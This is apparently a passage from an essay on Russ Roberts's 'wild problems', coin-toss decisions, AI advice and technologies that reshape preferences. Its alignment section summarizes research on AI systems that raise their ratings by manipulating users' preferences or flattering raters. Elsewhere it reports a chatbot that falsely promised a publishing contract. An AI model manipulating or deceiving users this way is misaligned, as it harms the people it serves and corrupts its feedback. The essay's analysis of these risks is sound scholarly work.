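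This reply works for some of the advice. People might not "test-drive the car" unless advised to, and the advice could be wrong, for instance if the trial is misleading. The line about hearts singing is less helpful, because someone torn between two careers may find that both make their heart sing, or that neither does.

Stetson, a reviewer on Substack, wanted a robust decision framework but got "a few heuristics and general guidance". He grants that this may be the best anyone can offer. Roberts can fairly answer that if wild problems have no formula, the book isn't at fault for not supplying one.

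But a framework could include an order of priority for rules that conflict, as they easily do, without being a formula. For example, someone may think they should marry out of respect for tradition, but hope to become a solitary scholar. Stetson also wanted Roberts to defend at least a minimal account of a good life, which would help readers decide between his rules.

### Letting a coin decide

The remaining rule comes from the Danish scientist and poet Piet Hein, who suggested tossing a coin when you can't decide, because while it is in the air you will notice which side you are hoping for. The toss is useful only as an easy way to discover a preference, and that preference may be just a fear of change. Roberts also warns against simply following one's gut.

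The Chicago economist Steven Levitt, co-author of *Freakonomics*, did use coin tosses to tell people what to do. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) describes a website he opened in January 2013 for people struggling with a decision. He recruited them mainly through Freakonomics media, but also through Reddit, the *Financial Times* and other outlets. Visitors picked a question, such as whether to quit their job, and a virtual coin toss determined whether they were told to make the change or to leave things as they were. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. He had 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about breaking up and 415 about having a child.

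After two months, 63% of respondents had made a decision that matched their coin toss, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On the questions that independent raters considered important, 56% had done so.

People who made a change were happier than people who didn't, but they may have differed in other ways. Levitt therefore compared everyone whose coin toss came up for change with everyone whose toss came up against it, and divided the difference in happiness by the difference in the share who changed. For important questions, he estimates that changing raised happiness by about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale after six months. After two months, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. He concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes, which fits Roberts's advice to try things.

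The estimate is less reliable than it looks. The coin changed the behavior of only about one person in nine on important questions, so the 2.2 points come from dividing a gap of roughly a quarter of a point between the two groups by one-ninth. If the coin affected happiness in any other way, such as by disappointing people who had hoped for permission to quit, the division would magnify that effect ninefold too.

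The participants were also unusual in that they tended to be young, male, highly educated and fond of Levitt's work, and were willing to use a coin toss to help make decisions about their lives. Those who followed the coin toss were somewhat more likely to answer the surveys. Because all the participants were already undecided, the results are weak evidence about contented spouses or employees.

Levitt shows that researchers can measure some results of big decisions, more than Roberts suggests when he describes these problems as resisting data. The clearest gains came from quitting jobs and ending relationships. The estimates for having a child or proposing marriage were too imprecise to show whether the effect was good or bad. The follow-up also ended after six months, before a child conceived after the toss would normally have been born.

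Roberts could answer that Levitt measured happiness, not flourishing. Someone may feel better six months after leaving a partner and still have broken a promise worth keeping. But Levitt also asked people at two months whether they had decided correctly and whether they would make the same choice again. Making a change made people more likely to say yes to both. Roberts relies on much the same evidence when he says that most parents wouldn't change a thing. If he trusts the parents' answers, he needs a reason to discount the answers of people who quit their jobs.

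## What follows for AI advice and for technologies that change their users?

Roberts argued that no app can tell people whether to go to Detroit in the first place. People now ask chatbots questions of that kind, including whether to leave a partner. A chatbot can draw on far more accounts of marriage than Darwin could have collected, and on whatever its user has written about themselves. If wild problems are hard mainly because people know too little, AI should make them easier.

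### Three kinds of choice

Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that AI can't make a choice rational unless the person's own values already settle it. He calls a choice easy if the person could in principle rank the options. For easy choices, AI saves time and corrects mistakes. Someone wondering whether to try shellfish, for example, can quickly learn that the chance of an allergic reaction is about 3%.

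Villiger calls a choice hard if the best options are on a par. Like Chang, he thinks people can settle such a choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it. Someone torn between medicine and philosophy might talk it over with a chatbot and realize that they want to be responsible for other people's well-being. Villiger doesn't mind if the chatbot wrote the sentence that persuaded them, as long as they recognize it as a reason and adopt it. But he objects to asking the chatbot which career to choose and simply obeying.

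AI that learns preferences from behavior has particular trouble with parity. A person who commits to tennis over soccer will keep choosing tennis, just like someone who always preferred it. The AI may infer a settled preference from those choices when the person still has a decision to make.

Villiger's remaining category is the transformative choice, such as whether to have a child. He thinks AI doesn't make a rational decision possible at all in these cases.

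### Predictors and simulated selves

In 2024 the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed software to predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. It would combine data on similar patients with the patient's own emails, blog posts and social media posts. Someone could build a similar predictor for people deciding whether to have a child.

Villiger replies that personal data predict nothing on their own. The software might count how many baby videos someone watches, but it also needs a generalization drawn from other people, such as that those who watch more of them value parenthood more. It could instead use a pattern in the user's own past, such as that the options they write about most warmly usually turn out well for them. But that pattern isn't specific to parenthood, and if people can't know what parenthood is like, their warm posts about it are poor evidence. Either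 way, Villiger says, the user doesn't learn what parenthood is worth to them.

Villiger is right about how the predictor works, but nearly any forecast about an individual works the same way. A doctor giving a prognosis also combines facts about the patient with what happened to other patients, and it is sensible to act on the result. Villiger's argument shows only that the prediction would be indirect, which doesn't make it wrong.

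He replies that even someone with accurate predictions would be alienated from the parent they would become. One proposed remedy is a digital twin, a language model adjusted to imitate a particular person. The twin could "become" a parent in simulation, and the user could then chat with it. Villiger points out that the user would be talking to something that imitates a parent but has never been one. He sees no reason to expect this to work better than talking to a real parent who used to resemble the user. How parenthood changes someone also depends on which child they have, and nobody can put that child into the simulation beforehand.

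Villiger assumes that the user is rational and can roughly judge the AI's accuracy, and that the AI is unbiased and draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist. These assumptions favor AI, so they strengthen his negative conclusion about transformative choices. His praise for AI in other choices is less well supported, because real chatbots have biases and sometimes flatter their users.

His claim that accurate digital twins are far from feasible can be tested. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported interviewing 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and building a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as well as the same people matched their own answers two weeks later. Tianyi Peng and colleagues got a much weaker result in 2025. Across 19 studies, the correlation between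 people's answers and those of their digital twins averaged about 0.2.

Even the better result concerns people whose lives had probably changed little in two weeks. To test Villiger's claim, researchers would have to simulate people before they had children, predict how they would answer as parents, and check the predictions once they became parents. If the predictions were accurate, it would be hard to maintain that parenthood's value to a particular person can't be known beforehand.

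Villiger's last argument is that even a perfect forecast of someone's future preferences wouldn't settle how much weight to give them against present ones, because that is a question about values. He is right about this, but he goes too far in concluding that the rational choice would still be undetermined. The weights matter only if the two sets of preferences disagree. If someone's present preferences and the preferences they would have as a parent both favor having a child, any reasonable weighting favors it too. An accurate predictor could identify such people and remove the vampire problem for them, though not for people like Pettigrew, who expected parenthood to change how he valued time with his friends.

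### Rankings that make the future look settled

AI advice may also do harm by seeming to answer more than it does. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) borrows Ullmann-Margalit's term "opting" for taking a big decision knowingly, aware of the life one is giving up. People drift instead when they take small steps without noticing that they are committing themselves. Ji worries that someone who accepts the top-ranked career on a screen seems to have opted but has really drifted. A system can estimate their chance of admission or employment, but they can't learn from that estimate what it would be like to become the person who has that career.

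One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months a chatbot praised his work, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It gave him a place to meet the agent, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the chat and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

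The story is sad, but it is mainly about false statements, and an honest chatbot would have prevented it. Ji's other example fits the argument better because nobody lies to the person making the decision. A student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to. Still, parents and college brochures have always made uncertain careers look safe. Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable, but says AI differs because it compresses a slow process of trying and revising into a finished plan. This is plausible, but Ji offers no experiment comparing people who saw a ranking with people who didn't.

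Ji proposes three duties for companies and institutions that use AI in such decisions. They should admit what a prediction can't settle. They should fit advice to people's circumstances, since a bad choice does more harm to someone with little money and few other people to ask. And they should help people return to paths that bad advice led them to abandon. Admitting limits is easy and would address much of the problem. Helping people return to abandoned paths is much harder, because someone would have to establish what the person would otherwise have done. Keeping records of why a system recommended a path, as Ji suggests, would make that easier.

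### Products that change what people want

People can still regret following a bad recommendation, but a product that changes what they want may also remove their regret about using it. Paul discussed this with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes manipulative design, in *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021).

The Center's summary of the conversation compares social media to the vampire's offer. It raises the questions of whether to go by people's preferences before or after they became users, and what informed consent could mean if a product changes the preferences people use to decide whether to consent. On this view, a company can't justify such a product just by showing that its users are glad they have it, because the product may have produced that gladness, in which case it is no better evidence than the contentment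 of Paul's vampires.

That is right, but it doesn't show that social media transforms most people. The summary lists becoming a TikTok influencer alongside becoming a parent and fighting in a war. Opening an account is a much smaller step, and people can delete the account.

The evidence that platforms affect their users is fairly good. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. It also cites a randomized study from before the 2018 American elections, in which people who stopped using Facebook followed the news less, became less polarized and reported greater well-being. Mood and polarization aren't core preferences, so neither study shows a personal transformation in Paul's sense. But the second suggests a partial way around the problem of later approval, because researchers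 can have some users stop for a while and see how they fare, which they can't do with parents.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The same difficulty arises in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Designers usually treat a person's preferences as fixed and train the system to satisfy them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what happens if the system can change those preferences.

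In their simplest case, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown it at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates it at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. If the system shows him the content at every one of H steps, Bob's ratings add up to:

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

This is positive whenever H is greater than 2. A system that maximizes the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it expects at least three steps with him, even if its designers didn't want that.

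A larger initial loss would only delay the result. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simplified class of cases with one irreversible change of preferences. If the person's average rating after the change can be higher than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either, since clickbait gets clicks immediately and users lose trust later.

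Designers could count different ratings instead, with these results for Bob:

| Ratings that count | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, given at least three steps |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even with a single step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, keeps him one |
| All of them: no version of Bob may find the result worse than inaction | Does nothing |

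Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either permits influence people would object to or is too cautious to be useful. They suggest that common ways of training chatbots resemble the rule that counts Bob's ratings at the end, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot could score well by flattering or persuading its raters.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same ratings could fit a case where the influence looks desirable, so it isn't obvious that the system should respect the original Bob. Suppose a coach gets a reluctant Bob to start running, and he comes to love it. Most people would approve of that change. The ratings alone therefore aren't enough to tell a good change from a bad one, and Roberts has the same trouble telling contented parents from contented vampires.

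Kanwal and Tran accept this analysis and think that requiring every version of a person to approve would often mean doing nothing. They propose letting AI influence preferences within limits. The person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values shouldn't conflict too much, and the person shouldn't regret what happened, judging by their final preferences.

Bob could pass both tests, because a thoroughly converted conspiracy theorist may have no inner conflict and no regrets. Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to rest on sound beliefs and to be protected from manipulation, which would rule out Bob's conversion if the conspiracies are false. Those requirements would help less with a game that someone comes to love at the expense of their friends, without believing anything false.

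### Is adopting a technology a wild problem?

A society deciding whether to adopt a technology like AI faces much of what Roberts describes. The outcomes are hard to foresee, people's values may change along the way, and going back may be impossible once jobs and schools depend on it. A 2026 letter in *Nature*, quoted in Briefly's *Study decision-making to understand how technology will affect behaviour*, objects to a proposal to forecast the effects of technologies by experiment. Citing Paul, the letter argues that new technologies can transform users' values in ways nobody can predict. "Nobody" is probably too strong, because if some towns or schools adopt a technology first, others can learn from them, much as prospective parents learn from parents.

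Most of Roberts's wild problems belong to what Arnold Kling, in his Econlib review of Roberts, calls the intimate world of friends, family and co-workers. Economists mostly advise on the remote world, where officials and executives make decisions about people they don't know, and they represent those people as a "typical agent".

An average is weak evidence about one person, but that matters much less when a decision affects millions of people. A transport minister deciding whether to allow driverless cars should care about the average number of deaths. The vampire problem is harder to avoid. If a technology changes what most people want, the average result may favor banning it when judged by their old preferences and keeping it when judged by their new ones.

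Releasing a chatbot also differs from having a child because it may change the lives of people who never asked for it. A parent mostly changes their own life, though the child and any partner have a stake too. Paul thinks a person may choose parenthood to discover who they would become, but a government could hardly give its citizens that kind of reason for adopting AI. It owes them reasons they could accept even if they don't share its curiosity or its ideals. Counting costs and benefits can help here by showing who loses, and Roberts's argument doesn't challenge that use.

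Often nobody makes the decision. Companies release products, people sign up one at a time, and schools adjust. Ullmann-Margalit would call much of this drifting. According to the description of Roberts's EconTalk episode *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026), Isaacson, a biographer, thinks AI's builders feel trapped in a race that none of them can pause.

Planners have an older term that fits some of this better. In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, described "wicked problems" such as poverty and crime. People disagree about how to define a given wicked problem, so there is no agreed test of a solution and no clear point at which to stop. Every attempt has lasting effects, so planners can't experiment freely. Rittel and Webber called problems such as solving an equation "tame" by contrast, nearly fifty years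 before Roberts used that word.

A wicked problem requires several parties who disagree, though their preferences may stay the same, while a wild problem can involve one person alone. Adopting AI seems to be a wicked problem, and it is also a wild one to the extent that it changes what people value. The difference affects how much of Roberts's advice applies. Roberts excuses the student who hates law school, but Rittel and Webber say that planners have no right to be wrong, because other people live with the consequences.

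### What Roberts says about AI

Roberts doesn't seem to have called AI a wild problem, though he may have done so in passing in one of the more than a thousand episodes of his podcast, EconTalk. He expressed some of the same concerns when he spoke to the economist Tyler Cowen on the show in February 2026. Cowen expected plenty of new jobs and more wealth. Roberts was also fairly optimistic, provided that people still have careers in which they can grow. He likes driverless cars but worried about what would happen if millions of drivers quickly lost their jobs.

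Roberts's main disagreement was with Cowen's phrase "better off". He took it to mean having more goods and services, and said people care about other things too. This applies his complaint about narrow utilitarianism to a whole economy. He was a little worried about a world with a lot of leisure, and added that work as a source of meaning is "not unimportant". Cowen was less worried. He granted that extra leisure would be bad for some people, but thought those who wanted to work would have more projects to manage than ever.

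They also disagreed about government. Cowen said he would vote for a leading AI model over most current leaders, although he expected people to use AI only as an aid. Roberts doubted that AI would be good at governing, because "you don't optimize governance" and governing is almost inherently about trade-offs. That view fits his rule of putting principles before trade-offs if Kling is right that intimate and remote decisions differ. A legislature has to weigh some people's interests against others', even though a person can refuse to trade away their own principles.
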